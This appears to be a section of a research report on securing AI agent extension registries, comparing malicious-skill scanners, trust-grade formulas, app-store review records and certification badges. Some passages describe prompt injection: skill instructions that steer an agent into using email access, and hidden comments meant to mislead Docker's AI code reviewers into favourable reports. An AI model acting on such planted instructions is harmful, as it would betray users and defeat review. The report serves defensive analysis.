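The scanners that used language models caught most of the malicious skills but also flagged hundreds of benign ones. *MalSkillBench* explains that a benign skill may also install helpers, run commands or ask for login tokens, so the model has to judge whether the task justifies these actions. VirusTotal and Snyk required clearer evidence and missed more than two-thirds of the attacks.

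VirusTotal's 26% precision is probably too high. The benign skills in the test were popular ones that had already passed ClawHub's screening, which includes VirusTotal, so most of its false alarms had been removed before the test. In the data from Koc and colleagues, VirusTotal flagged 4.4% of the skills that ClawHub finally judged clean. At that false-positive rate and the same recall, its precision on a typical registry would be about 0.8%.

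The choice of malicious skills matters just as much. On the 703 real ones in the collection, VirusTotal's recall rose from 21.6% to 87.9%, while AI-Infra-Guard's fell from 86.6% to 74.0%. Two accounts had published 81% of those skills, so a scanner that recognised their methods did very well. VirusTotal may also have benefited because the researchers found the skills through public reports, which antivirus companies read too. VirusTotal is therefore more useful against a repeat of a known campaign than its overall recall suggests, but it offers much less protection against an attack written entirely in a skill's instructions.

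Other tests also found that false alarms are common. *SkillGate* (2026) tested two existing scanners on 1,650 skills, of which 9.1% were malicious. At their best settings, one scanner wrongly flagged 50.4% of the harmless skills and the other 17.4%, partly because ordinary text contained security terms.

Newer scanners combine several methods. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gives a language model the skill's text, the matches from static rules and a record of its sandbox run. The system caught 68 of 80 malicious skills and wrongly flagged five of 60 benign ones, for a precision of 93% and a recall of 85%. Cisco's scanner with a language model caught the same share of malicious skills but wrongly flagged 40 of the benign ones.

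The sandbox record made the biggest difference. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.70 when the model had only the skill's text, 0.85 with the sandbox record and 0.89 with the static matches as well. The system still raised five false alarms among 60 skills, or 8.3%. At that rate, under 2% of its alarms would be correct on a registry where 0.16% of skills are malicious.

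*SkillLite* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that uses a small language model, so an organisation can run it without sending private code to an outside company. Ordinary programs first collect suspicious passages, and the model then judges whether the skill's purpose explains them. On *MalSkillBench*, the scanner takes about 27 seconds per skill and reaches an F1 of 0.905, compared with 0.886 for the best scanner in the original test. Its F1 was lower, at 0.807, on a separate benchmark based on real malicious skills.

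High scores can also come from learning the quirks of a test collection. In *MaliciousSkillBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) combined 9,740 skills from several public collections and trained simple text classifiers on them. When they split the skills at random into training and test sets, the best classifier had an F1 score, averaged over malicious and benign skills, of 0.932. On collections it had never seen, the score fell to 0.665. It still caught 95.6% of the malicious skills, but it also flagged 62.4% of the benign ones, apparently because it treated unfamiliar skills as dangerous. A registry should therefore be sceptical of a scanner tested only on skills from the same sources as its training data.

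### What goes into a trust grade

A trust grade can make a scan result easier to use, but it often includes many factors besides security. Three public scores for MCP servers show how much these grades vary. The operators' pages are good evidence of what their formulas contain, but not of whether the scores predict safety.

Archestra scores each of the about 900 servers in its catalogue out of 100. The largest part of the score rewards support for more features of the protocol, as Chi explains in *How the Archestra MCP server quality score works*. SpiderRating's *Scoring & Grades* describes a score from 0 to 10 that converts to a letter from A to F. The score in Dominion Observatory's *What Is an MCP Server Trust Score?* (2026) runs from 0 to 100 and depends mainly on how well a server responds to calls.

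| Score | Input | Weight | What it mainly measures | Can the publisher control it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archestra | Protocol features | 40% | Completeness | Yes, by adding features |
| Archestra | GitHub stars, contributors and issues | 20% | Popularity | Partly, since stars are for sale |
| Archestra | Documentation | 20% | Tidiness | Yes, by writing it |
| Archestra | Dependencies, releases and automated builds | 20% | Tidiness, some safety | Yes |
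| SpiderRating | Tool descriptions | 38% | Tidiness | Yes, by writing them |
| SpiderRating | Static security rules | 34% | Safety | Partly, by fixing what the rules find |
| SpiderRating | Licence, maintenance and popularity | 28% | Tidiness, popularity | Mostly |
| Dominion Observatory | Uptime, speed, successful calls and consistency | 70% | Reliability | Yes, by running a good service |
| Dominion Observatory | Metadata, documentation and GitHub activity | 30% | Tidiness, popularity | Mostly |

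A publisher's control over an input isn't always a problem. Users benefit when a publisher improves its documentation to raise its documentation score, although a publisher who intends to steal from them can write good documentation just as easily.

A calendar server that steals passwords could score 80 points from Archestra with no GitHub stars if it supports every feature and has good documentation and tidy code. The documentation score also considers whether the publisher has linked to Archestra's catalogue or badge. Rewarding extra features can also work against safety, since a server that can only read a calendar is usually less dangerous than one that can do much more.

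Chi states these limits clearly. The score is meant to help users decide which servers deserve another half hour of evaluation, which is a sensible use of a quality score. Chi recommends an independent review even for a server that scores 95, and Archestra relies on a sandbox for protection. However, people who see only the number may not know that Chi recommends a review.

Dominion Observatory's use of the word "trust" is more likely to mislead. Its page defines trust as reliability, but a server could be fast and always available while copying every message to an attacker.

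SpiderRating calls its score a security rating, although security analysis accounts for only about a third of it. The weights are also a matter of choice. Another of its pages, *How We Score MCP Servers*, gives security 40%, descriptions 35% and metadata 25%. Suppose a server gets 9 for descriptions, 3.5 for security and 9 for metadata:

- With the weights in the table, it scores 7.1, which is a B.
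- With the other weights, it scores 6.8, which is a C.

Some scores leave out security. Arcade's *How We Score Every MCP Server* grades servers that run on the user's computer by their tool definitions, use of the protocol and level of support. Security counts only for servers that run remotely, where it makes up 30% of the grade.

A good description may earn a harmful server both a better grade and more use by agents. Glama cites research in which language models chose tools with well-written descriptions 260% more often than poorly documented ones.

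### Why an average can hide a theft

Suppose a trust grade averages seven factors, each out of 100. A calendar skill gets full marks for documentation, popularity, maintenance, speed, reliability and design, but it steals passwords, so it gets zero for security:

(6 × 100 + 0) / 7 = 86

Most people would read 86 as a good score, although nothing in the other six factors makes up for stolen passwords.

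Published formulas have the same weakness. A trust-score tool listed on Glama gives security a weight of 25% and awards a B for 60 to 79 points. A server with zero for security and full marks for everything else would score 75, a B. Raising the security weight to 40% would lower that score only to 60, which is still a B.

SpiderRating deals with this through an override. A critical finding, such as a password written into the code or a hidden way for an outsider to control the computer, produces an F whatever the other scores are. This is much better than a plain average, but if the scanner misses the problem, a malicious server still gets full credit for its documentation. An override also makes false alarms more harmful, because one mistaken finding can fail a legitimate server. SpiderRating lets publishers dispute a grade and says it reviews disputes within 48 hours.

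A formula can also give extra weight to the worst result. For tool descriptions, Glama adds 60% of the average score to 40% of the lowest, so one badly described tool lowers the whole server's score. Applied to the seven factors above, this formula would reduce the score from 86 to 51, which is a clearer warning but still too high for an extension that steals passwords.

Truong-Le and colleagues avoid averaging when they score behaviour in their sandbox. Higher numbers mean more danger:

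score = strongest finding + 0.1 × (sum of the other findings) + bonus, up to a maximum of 100

The bonus is at most 15 points and rewards independent pieces of evidence. Findings of 70, 40 and 40 give a score of 78 before any bonus (70 plus 0.1 times the sum of the other two), whereas their average is 50. A finding of 100 gives a score of 100 no matter how many minor findings accompany it. The researchers chose the 0.1 and the bonuses and did not test how much their results depend on them.

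A registry operator can also show separate ratings instead of a single grade. OpenClaw's *Security Audits* explains that ClawHub now shows both a risk level, which describes how much power a skill has when used as intended, and an audit status, which indicates how users should respond. A "Pass" status means only that the audit found no visible issue above low risk. A skill that publishes posts might be rated "Medium" risk and marked "Review" because it can act through the user's account, even if nothing suggests bad intent. Users have more to read than with one grade, but they can see whether the concern is the skill's power or possible bad intent.

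Missing evidence also needs its own label. MCP Trust Registry, a small project listed on Glama, shows a danger grade from A to F and a separate transparency rating. A low grade with low transparency means "cannot verify safe", and servers the project hasn't scanned get no letter. It also publishes the date of each scan, which matters because the project stopped its weekly rescans in July 2026 and its public grades have not changed since.

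## Review before listing: the record of mobile and browser stores

With a scanner verdict or trust grade, users still decide for themselves whether to install an extension, whereas a store that reviews extensions before listing them shows users only those it has accepted. Apple has reviewed phone apps since 2008, and Google has run the Chrome Web Store since 2011, so both have a much longer record than any agent registry.

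### From submission to appeal

Suppose a developer submits a calendar app to Apple's App Store. Apple's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026) and Apple's *Commitments Concerning App Certainty and Developer Requests for Interoperability* (2026), a set of promises to the UK's competition regulator, describe roughly these steps:

1. The developer uploads the app.
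2. Programs search it for malicious patterns and compare it with other apps. If it is an update, they also flag suspicious changes since the last version.
3. Human reviewers check the app against Apple's published guidelines, concentrating on what the programs flagged.
4. Apple approves or rejects the app. It aims to decide 90% of submissions within 24 hours, and it tells rejected developers how they broke the guidelines.
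5. A rejected developer can fix the problem and resubmit, or appeal to Apple's App Review Board. The board also hears challenges to the guidelines themselves.

Updates go through review too. In 2025, Apple rejected nearly 800,000 of them, along with over 1.2 million new apps.

Google Play works in a similar way. Google runs over 10,000 safety checks on every app, uses generative AI models to help its human reviewers, and keeps rechecking apps after publication. Developers can also run some checks before submitting an app to catch simple mistakes, such as a broken privacy policy link.

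The Chrome Web Store requires extensions to request as few permissions as possible, and it forbids hidden code and near-duplicates of existing extensions. According to Malwarebytes' *“Sleeper” browser extensions woke up as spyware on 4 million devices*, Google vets new extensions carefully but pays less attention to updates, so attackers can publish a clean extension and add malicious code later.

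Apple receives too many app submissions for human review to be very deep. It reviewed 9.1 million in 2025, and PPC Land's *Apple pulled App Store ads that had served 12.3 million impressions* puts Apple's content moderation staff at 687 in the first half of 2026. If those people handled every submission, they would have about nine minutes for each. The staff figure comes from a European regulatory filing and may not match the review team exactly, but even twice as many reviewers would have under 20 minutes per submission.

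### What the annual figures count

Apple and Google publish yearly totals of what they block. The 2025 figures below come from Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report*, its fraud summary and Google's own review of the year. The 2024 figures come from AppleInsider's *Millions of apps were denied by Apple in 2024 amid fraud crackdown* and Mobile Marketing Reads' *Google blocked 1.75 million policy-violating apps and banned 80,000 developers*.

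| | Apple's App Store | Google Play |
|---|---|---|
| Turned away in 2025 | 2.09 million submissions | over 1.75 million apps |
| Turned away in 2024 | 1.93 million submissions | 2.36 million apps |
| Developer accounts closed in 2025 | 193,035 | over 80,000 |
| Developer accounts closed in 2024 | 146,747 | 158,000 |
| Fake or spam ratings and reviews blocked in 2025 | nearly 195 million | 160 million |

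The two columns aren't directly comparable, because Apple counts submissions, and one app can fail several times before it passes. The last row shows how much fake feedback a large store attracts. Apple blocked about 15% of the ratings and reviews it processed.

Most of Apple's rejections had little to do with security. It cited its performance guidelines, which cover problems like crashes and unfinished features, in 1.35 million rejections. It cited its safety guidelines, which also cover offensive content, in only 151,159, or about 7% of rejected submissions. Apple will have rejected some dangerous apps for other reasons, since it also rejected over 443,000 submissions for privacy violations and over 22,000 for hidden or undocumented features.

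Removals are a better guide to what review misses, because every removed app had first got into the store. Apple removed 166,899 apps in 2025, including 90,608 for fraud and 72,271 in a clean-up of outdated apps. Nearly 59,000 of the removed apps were what Apple calls bait-and-switch apps, such as a calculator or puzzle game that the developer turned into a tool for financial fraud after approval. Removals for fraud more than doubled from 38,315 in 2024, either because more fraudulent apps got through or because Apple got better at finding them.

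Counts of blocked apps are ambiguous for the same reason. Suppose a store blocks a million harmful apps in a year. If it catches 99% of harmful apps, about 10,000 get through, but if it catches 90%, about 111,000 do. In general:

missed = blocked × (1 − r) / r

Neither company's annual figures include the share of harmful apps that its store catches, so an outsider can't calculate how many its store missed.

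A fall in the number of banned developer accounts is hard to interpret. Google Play banned 333,000 accounts in 2023, 158,000 in 2024 and just over 80,000 in 2025. Google says its protections are discouraging attackers, which is plausible, since it began requiring developers to verify their identities in 2023. But the number would also fall if attackers had become better at avoiding detection.

### Official stores and other sources of apps

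Researchers have to look at users' devices to find out how many harmful apps reach users. *How Did That Get In My Phone?* (2020) used records from June to September 2019 covering 12 million Android devices owned by a security company's customers. The records usually showed which program had installed each app, such as Google Play, another store or a web browser. The researchers counted an app as unwanted if enough of VirusTotal's antivirus engines flagged it, so their figures include adware as well as malware.

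Of the apps people installed from Google Play, 0.6% were unwanted, compared with 3.2% from alternative stores and 3.8% from websites. Google Play was the safest large source, but it still delivered 67% of unwanted installs because it accounted for 87% of all installs.

The alternative stores run by Amazon and the phone maker Vivo were almost as safe as Google Play, but in other leading alternative stores the chance of getting an unwanted app was up to 19 times higher. How a store is run therefore seems to matter more than whether it is official.

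On these figures, web downloads were about six times as risky as Google Play, far below the 50 and 90 times Google has quoted in support of developer verification. Part of the gap is probably because Google compared malware rates, while the study also counted adware. The data are also several years apart.

The study can't show how much of Google Play's advantage comes from review. People who install apps from websites may be looking for pirated games or other risky software, and might have installed harmful apps anyway. The true rates were probably also higher than the published ones, because the researchers had VirusTotal reports for only 13% of the app files and treated the rest as harmless.

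Official stores may not remove harmful apps faster than third-party stores. *A Large-scale Temporal Measurement of Android Malicious Apps* (Shen, Vervier and Stringhini, 2022) used detections from 11.7 million devices in 2019 and 2020 to estimate that harmful apps stayed on Google Play for an average of 77 days, compared with 34 days in third-party stores.

Their method probably exaggerates that difference. They couldn't see when a store removed an app, so they measured the time between the app's first and last new installations on the monitored devices. The more customers a store has, the more likely it is that one of them will install an app just before the store removes it, so harmful apps will appear to last longer in a large store even if it removes them as quickly as a small one does.

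Shen and colleagues' findings also strongly support stopping harmful apps before anyone installs them. Users kept an app for another 24 days on average after the security software warned them about it, and some harmful apps moved to a second store after disappearing from the first.

Review can also make developers disclose more. *Surveillance Disguised as Protection* (2025) compared 20 parental-control apps from Google Play with 20 from elsewhere. Twelve of the Google Play apps identified the services that received users' data, but only one of the others named any recipient. Of the 20 apps from elsewhere, 17 told parents to switch off Google Play Protect, Android's built-in malware scanner, which might otherwise have disabled them. Disclosures can be false, but reviewers and researchers can check them against what the app does.

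### How malicious extensions got past the Chrome Web Store

Browser extensions resemble agent extensions more closely than phone apps do, because they often work inside accounts that the user has already logged in to. In *Trends and Lessons from Three Years Fighting Malicious Extensions*, Google researchers Jagpal, Dingle and colleagues (2015) gave an early account of malicious extensions and described WebEval, a system for detecting them with a reported detection rate of 96.5%. That rate can only refer to malware that Google eventually identified.

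Over three years, Google detected 9,523 malicious extensions, nearly 10% of all submissions. It removed half of the malicious extensions within 25 minutes of their creation. Fewer than 100 of them, about 1%, escaped immediate detection, but those infected over 50 million Chrome users. A store could therefore stop almost all malicious extensions without preventing most of the harm.

In *Did I Vet You Before?*, Moreno, Vallina-Rodriguez and Tapiador (2024) studied the store from outside. They collected 366,617 extensions between March 2020 and March 2024, along with the labels Google gives to items it removes. (The paper calls an extension "vetted" if Google removed it.) Their tool, SimExt, groups similar extensions by what they declare and which browser functions they call. They treated a whole group as infringing if Google had removed at least one member.

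This produced 6,444 infringing groups containing 100,957 extensions. Google had removed 72% of the extensions and developers had withdrawn another 11%. The remaining 17,021 were still in the store. The paper's main finding is that 86% of the infringing extensions were republished, meaning they were identical or extremely similar to an item Google had already removed.

The finding is weaker evidence about malware than it might seem. In the 65 largest groups, 83% of the extensions replaced the browser's new-tab page, mostly to show pictures of a particular celebrity, car or cartoon. Google did not ban large sets of near-identical wallpaper extensions until June 2021, so some developers may have broken no rule when they uploaded theirs. The count also seems to include copies that developers uploaded while the original was still in the store, before Google had a removal to learn from.

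SimExt's groups were also imperfect. It correctly judged whether two extensions were similar in 83.2% of 220 test pairs. One of its groups contained 878 kiosk apps, which display a website on a public screen. Google had removed about 100 of them and left 717 in the store. All 717 count as infringing, although groups like this need closer inspection, according to the paper.

Still, Moreno and colleagues identified a real weakness, because comparing new uploads with past removals is fairly easy and would have caught many copies. Google could also have been stricter with publishers. Its policy is to suspend those who repeatedly break the rules, but of the 6,156 publishers with more than one removed extension, 663 still had infringing extensions in the store.

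Google was also slow to remove what it had let in. The median lifetime was 282 days for malware and 581 days for all infringing extensions. These figures are compatible with the 25 minutes that Google reported in 2015, even if performance stayed the same, because Moreno and colleagues checked the store once a day and would have missed most extensions that lasted only minutes. Malware that gets past the first checks seems to survive for months. Hsu and colleagues estimated that malicious, vulnerable and policy-breaking extensions had affected almost 350 million users.

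Moreno and colleagues reported 180 extensions to Google after checking each by hand. Google soon removed 23 of them, which had no content and came from corporate Google accounts, but it had not officially responded by the time they finished the paper.

### Removed from Chrome, still available on Edge

Microsoft's Edge browser has its own extension store, where developers can publish their Chrome extensions almost unchanged. *Two Heads are Better Than One* (Chaudhry, Dalla Valle and Fass, February 2026) presented the first study of malware that Google had removed from its store and Microsoft had not.

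The researchers started with 6,000 pairs of Chrome and Edge extensions that had similar names and descriptions. In 79 pairs, Google had labelled at least one Chrome version as malware. The researchers then compared the structure of the code, ignoring variable names because developers' tools often change them automatically. In 28 pairs, an Edge version closely matched a Chrome version that Google had removed.

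The researchers installed and inspected these Edge extensions and confirmed that 13 were malicious. Eleven were still in the store in March 2025, with almost 134,000 users. They had outlasted their Chrome counterparts by an average of 551 days.

One extension was a screen recorder advertised to "privacy-conscious users". Every two days, it sent an outside server the user's Facebook cookies, which can keep someone logged in without a password. Google removed the Chrome version on 29 August 2024. The Edge version got two updates soon afterwards and stayed in the store for more than a year.

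On 16 December 2025, Chaudhry and colleagues reported to Microsoft seven malicious extensions that were still available. Within a day, Microsoft had confirmed and removed five of them, which had 56,055 users. Google's removal labels are available to outsiders, so Microsoft could have compared its own listings with them months earlier. A daily comparison would still miss some extensions because attackers can publish under different names in each store. The count of 13 extensions is a minimum for the same reason.

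Google's findings rarely reached antivirus companies either. Moreno and colleagues searched VirusTotal for 5,647 extensions that Google had labelled as malware. Nobody had ever uploaded 95% of them, and antivirus engines flagged only 83.

A store that automatically copied another store's removals would also copy its mistakes. For seven of the 28 pairs, Chaudhry and colleagues couldn't find conclusive evidence of malicious behaviour even in the Chrome versions, although Google had labelled them as malware. Google may have known something they didn't, or it may have been wrong. A removal elsewhere is therefore a good reason for immediate human review, but not always for immediate removal.

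Google also lets some removed extensions return to the Chrome Web Store. Chaudhry and colleagues found 104 returned extensions that Google had at some point removed for malware. A return can be justified if the developer deleted the harmful code or Google had removed the extension by mistake. Of the 65 that were active during the study, 59 had received updates, which is consistent with developers deleting harmful code, though the updates could have been unrelated.

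An extension called Unblock Youku left the store and returned several times between November 2022 and July 2024, mostly without any change to its version. Google gave malware as the reason only in March 2025, eight months after the final removal. The 104 therefore seem to include extensions that returned before Google had called them malware. In 21 cases, the stated reason changed even though the extension had been removed only once.

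Of the 216,299 extensions removed from Chrome in the data, 72% had no stated reason, so outsiders can't tell whether Google or the developers removed them. Edge and Firefox don't publish removal reasons. When an extension disappears from the store, users therefore often can't tell whether to uninstall it and change their passwords.

### What review costs developers

Review delays every release, including security fixes. Apple aims to review 90% of submissions within 24 hours, but the remaining 10% amounts to hundreds of thousands of submissions a year that may take longer. Apple offers faster review for urgent cases such as a critical bug.

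Reviewers can also treat similar extensions very differently. In one group of about 2,500 almost identical wallpaper extensions, Google labelled 829 as policy violations, 899 as minor policy violations and 822 as malware. Moreno and colleagues examined a random sample and found no meaningful difference in behaviour. They also inspected 90 widely used extensions that Google had labelled as malware and for which VirusTotal had no record, and found no clear reason for the label on 29. These labels matter to honest developers, since being accused of distributing malware is much more serious than being accused of breaking a rule about duplicates.

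Developers rarely win appeals against removal. Apple received 26,305 app removal appeals in 2025 and restored 423 apps, or 1.6%. It also restored 499 developer accounts after 10,127 appeals. Apple says most appeals should fail because most of these cases involve fraud or illegality. That may well be right, but a store that rarely admitted mistakes would produce similar figures. Reversals were somewhat more common in a separate complaints system, though it handled very few cases. Apple's *App Store annual report on P2B internal complaint-handling system* reports that the company reversed five of 48 decisions, some of them after developers provided more information.

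The store's owner may also be reviewing its own competitors. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that Apple's and Google's systems run 90–100% of the country's smartphones, according to National Technology News' *Apple and Google agree app store commitments with CMA*. A developer whom both companies reject therefore has almost no other way to reach British phone users. In *Improving the way Apple and Google deliver app store services* (2026), the CMA asked for fair and objective reviews that don't discriminate against rival apps, with clear timetables and explanations.

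Apple and Google offered voluntary commitments, which took effect in April 2026. Apple promised to keep its review team independent of the teams that make its own apps, and to restrict access to the confidential information that developers submit. Google's *An update on the CMA’s assessment of our mobile ecosystem* (2026) describes the company's existing practices as fair, objective and transparent.

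Critics doubt that the commitments will change much. PPC Land's *UK watchdog lets Apple and Google write their own rulebook* notes that the companies will monitor themselves through reports and public statements. Epic Games, which has fought Apple in court, said the commitments did not go far enough, according to PocketGamer.biz's *CMA secures fairness commitments from Apple and Google for UK app stores*. Apple's first annual report on its app review commitments isn't due until March 2027, so there is little evidence yet of their effect.

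A current dispute shows why developers want clear reasons for removals. Rave, an app for watching films with friends, sued Apple in May 2026 over its removal from the App Store in August 2025. *Apple shares App Store safety stats* (iphonewalle.netlify.app, 2026) reports that Rave claims Apple cited unspecified fraud allegations and vague concerns about content moderation. This is only Rave's side of the case. But when a store won't explain a removal, the developer can't fix or contest the problem, and outsiders can't tell whether the removal was justified or meant to weaken a competitor.

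Apple defends central control by arguing that most people can't judge apps for themselves. *Building a Trusted Ecosystem for Millions of Apps* calls this "a very difficult task even for experts" and argues that third-party stores don't vet apps well enough. The Android data from 2019 partly support this, since alternative stores were about five times as risky as Google Play on average. However, Amazon's store was almost as safe as Google Play, so the evidence for careful review is stronger than the evidence for letting only one company do it.

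### What carries over to agent extensions

Store review works partly because the operating system limits what an app can do. A phone app runs in a sandbox that blocks access to other apps' files, and it must declare the permissions it requests, such as access to contacts or the microphone. A reviewer can ask why a torch app needs someone's contacts. If the reviewer misses the problem, the user can still refuse the permission, and the phone will enforce that choice. Browser extensions also declare permissions, although many request very broad ones.

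Many skills have neither a sandbox nor a list of permissions. A calendar skill doesn't need to request email access if the agent already has it, because one sentence in the skill's instructions can direct the agent to use it. A reviewer must therefore predict how a language model will act on those instructions, which may depend on the model and the user's request. Agent registries would need enforceable permissions as well as reviewers to match the protection that phone users get.

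Even when extensions declare their permissions, someone also has to refuse the unnecessary ones. Skills for Amazon's Alexa voice assistant are a precedent. *Who's Watching You Zoom?* (2025) describes research on over 90,000 skills. Only 24.2% had privacy policies, and the research found that skills asked for more permissions over time.

Bait-and-switch is a bigger problem for online MCP servers than for phone apps, because the publisher can change the code without submitting an update. A registry would have to keep testing such servers after listing them.

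Human review of skills may be more practical than it sounds. ClawHub had 65,175 skills in June 2026, and five full-time reviewers spending nine minutes on each could read them all in about a year. They would need more time for updates and new skills, and a single account can upload hundreds in a day. Nine minutes might also be too short to notice a few harmful lines in a long skill.

Skill registries would do well to compare new uploads with past removals, a check that Google neglected. It could easily have matched the 85 skills that one attacker built from a single template, or the renamed copy of the fake "clawhub" skill. Registries could also notify each other of removals, with the reason and a copy of the files, so that each could check its own listings within a day.

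Attackers can use a language model to reword a skill's text, which would defeat a simple text comparison. A registry would therefore also need to compare the scripts that skills run and the servers they contact, which are harder for an attacker to replace.

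## Certification tiers and curated catalogues

A store that reviews every submission gives users the same assurance about everything it lists. Some stores also divide their listings into certification tiers, with labels such as "verified" or "featured" for extensions or publishers that have met extra conditions. These labels are useful only to people who know what the conditions are.

### What a badge can mean

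Badges on extensions make at least five different claims:

- The operator knows who the publisher is. Docker (2025), a company whose software runs programs in isolated containers, marks some servers in its MCP Catalog as coming from a "known publisher". The blue check in Visual Studio Code makes a similar claim.
- The publisher has followed the rules. According to Google's *Discovery on the Chrome Web Store*, the Established Publisher badge goes automatically to publishers with a verified identity and a good record with Google.
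- Someone has tested the extension. Anthropic gives its Verified label to connectors whose tools it has tested for quality and compatibility.
- The operator built the program from known source code. Docker does this for the servers that it packages itself.
- The store recommends the extension, as Google did with Chrome's "Featured" badge.

A calendar server that copies its users' events to a stranger could qualify for most of these tiers and catalogues. Its publisher could be a registered company with a clean record, its design could be excellent, and Docker could build it faithfully from public source code that includes the instructions to copy the events. Testing might expose the copying, but only if the tester looks for data theft as well as broken tools.

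Press coverage suggests that people read badges more broadly. Android Central's *What are Chrome Web Store badges?* says that Chrome's badges verify that an extension comes from a trusted source. Chrome Unboxed swapped the criteria for the two Chrome badges and said that "Featured" would make it easier to trust a developer or extension. Tallyfy, which makes workflow software, advises other companies in *How to list your MCP server in Claude Connectors Directory* that a listing carries a trust signal because Anthropic screens entry. It also calls the listing the "verified status", although the directory now includes connectors without the Verified label. Three web pages can't show how many users make such mistakes, but most users probably know less about badges than these writers do.

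Operators encourage the confusion with their wording. Docker uses the label "known publisher", but in a caption in its announcement it describes the same publisher as "known, trusted". Google describes its badges as a signal of "quality and trust", and in a 2025 FAQ, Anthropic called its directory a "trusted place" to find good MCP servers.

A badge is also less informative when most extensions have it. Google says nearly 75% of the extensions in the Chrome Web Store qualify for its Established Publisher badge. Even if no malicious extension had the badge, an extension without it would be at most four times as likely to be malicious as the average one, because about a quarter of the store lacks it.

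### Docker's MCP Catalog

Docker accepts submissions from outside developers and reviews the code of both "known publisher" and community servers. For servers that run on the user's own computer, the process works like this:

1. The server's entry names one exact commit, a saved state of its source code that a cryptographic hash identifies. Docker's automated checks reject an entry without one.
2. Docker builds the server from that commit and records the hash in the finished package, where users can check it.
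3. Every night, a program looks for newer code from the developer. If it finds any, it proposes moving the entry to the new commit.
4. Two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, review the changes and write reports. A critical finding blocks the update, while less serious findings produce a warning or let the update pass.
5. A person makes the final decision.

The nightly process closes the gap in update checks that attackers exploited in the Chrome Web Store. It also ensures that users get the code Docker reviewed. A developer can move a version label such as "latest" to different code, but changing the code changes its hash.

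Attackers can target the reviewing agents by hiding instructions in a code comment or file name. Docker therefore runs the agents without direct internet access or secret keys, and keeps only a report and a list of labels from each review. This limits the damage a manipulated agent can do, but a hidden instruction could still lead it to write a favourable report. The human decision helps guard against this. In December 2025, Docker's staff were still reading the reports, but the company planned to approve most updates automatically once it had tuned the system.

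Docker said its reviews had found several logic errors with security implications and nothing malicious. The catalogue may have been free of malware, or the reviewers may have missed some, and the announcement reports no test of how much they would catch. It includes no formal disclaimer, though it says the publisher labels should provide context on a server's origin. Pinning a commit also can't prevent changes to a server that runs on its publisher's own computers.

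### Anthropic's directories

Anyone with a paid Claude plan can submit to Anthropic's Connectors Directory, except that on team and enterprise plans only an owner can. Anthropic doesn't require publishers to prove that they own a domain, whereas the MCP Registry does for domain-based names. The curated directory relies more on review than the open registry does.

Anthropic requires every connector to have clear instructions and to label each tool as read-only or able to make destructive changes. Connectors to services that need a login must use OAuth, a standard that lets users grant access without sharing their password. Anthropic also publishes a checklist organised around the most common reasons for rejection, so developers can fix problems before they submit.

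Anthropic's *Connector verification* says that connectors in the Community tier have passed automated checks but have had no in-depth review. This version of the page says Anthropic has reviewed Verified connectors "for quality and security". A second version also mentions security, but a third says that Anthropic tested the tools for quality and compatibility, and that the label "isn't a security audit". Users who have seen only one of the first two versions could reasonably expect much more than the disclaimer supports.

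The labels do little to limit what a connector can do. Community connectors may lose some display features, such as web pages embedded in Claude, but once a user connects one, its tools have the same access as those of any other connector. Anthropic also ranks the directory by usage and makes every listed connector eligible for suggestions during a conversation, so a Community connector can reach users who weren't looking for it.

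Anthropic says it conducts initial and ongoing reviews, and the directory's terms let it remove a listing at any time for any reason. But the developer still operates the connector, so a harmful change could reach users before the next review. If the developer moves the connector to a new address and Anthropic updates the listing, existing users stay connected to the old address, which the listing's label no longer covers. Claude then shows their connection as "Custom".

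Anthropic runs basic automated checks on submitted plugins and gives some an "Anthropic Verified" badge after an additional review of quality and safety. It warns that there are limits to what it can review. Users of the coding agent Claude Code have to add Anthropic's community marketplace manually. Anthropic pins each plugin there to one commit, which fixes the plugin's files but not the behaviour of any outside service they contact.

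### DeepSeek's planned store

The Chinese AI company DeepSeek released its open-source agent platform, Harness, on 13 August 2026. By 4 November it had about 35,000 third-party plugins, and about 60% of active users had made or installed at least one, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek Harness日活达154万，第三方插件增至3.5万个* (2026). TechNode's *DeepSeek plans official plugin marketplace as Harness daily users reach 1.54 million* (2026) reports that the company plans to open an official marketplace, improve plugin security and start a support programme that would recommend developers' work and reward them with tokens, the units that measure model use. Neither outlet reports who may publish in the marketplace, what DeepSeek will check or whether it will check updates.

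In the meantime, users have to find plugins elsewhere. 智东西's *DeepSeek Harness不可错过的12款神器！还有崔添翼推荐的* (2026) explains that an experimental feature lets them add third-party plugin indexes and install from them. The article recommends 12 projects, chosen for their GitHub stars, social media popularity and endorsements from well-known developers. It highlights two plugins recommended by Cui Tianyi, who leads the Harness team. Such a recommendation already works much like a "featured" badge, but without published criteria.

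DeepSeek's *Safe Use Policy* tells users to install only reviewed plugins from trusted sources. This is good advice but hard to follow with 35,000 plugins and no official reviewer. The policy also recommends running Harness in a separate virtual machine or container with limited privileges. That matters because a plugin could read the user's API key even at the strictest security setting, according to 雷峰网's *DeepSeek Harness 的插件体验短板*, published in September. If DeepSeek doesn't fix this problem, users will have no working permission system and will have to rely on badges in its new store far more than they would for phone apps.

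### What Chrome's "Featured" badge promised

Google created the Featured badge for Chrome extensions that follow its technical best practices and meet a high standard of design and user experience. Google's *Find great extensions with new Chrome Web Store badges* says that Chrome employees evaluated each extension by hand. Developers could nominate their own extensions. An earlier version of Google's *Discovery on the Chrome Web Store* required a nominated extension to be public, support English, have no active policy violations, and offer its core features without an extra login or payment.

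Most of these conditions concern how well an extension works. The rule about violations comes closest to a safety check, but Google can enforce it only against violations it has found, and malware has often stayed in the store for months. The badge did not mean that anyone had audited the code for theft, that the extension would stay the same after an update, or that the developer wouldn't sell the extension to someone else.

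Google withdrew badges, but developers couldn't always find out why. In *Featured Badge Removed. Can't understand why*, Dewde (2025) asked about an unchanged extension that had lost its badge. Oliver Dunk of Google replied that the company reviews items periodically and generally doesn't share specific reasons, but he suggested that the extension's request for access to every website might be the cause. The following April, the developer of Screenity, an extension with over 277,000 users, complained in *Long-standing featured extension lost badge after routine update* (alyss..., 2026) that it had lost its badge after a maintenance update that requested no new permissions.

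A developer who loses the badge could lose users, because Google's *Announcement* said that badges might bring higher search rankings and promotion. Secrecy makes the criteria harder to game, but it also prevents honest developers from fixing the problem and users from learning whether it affects them.

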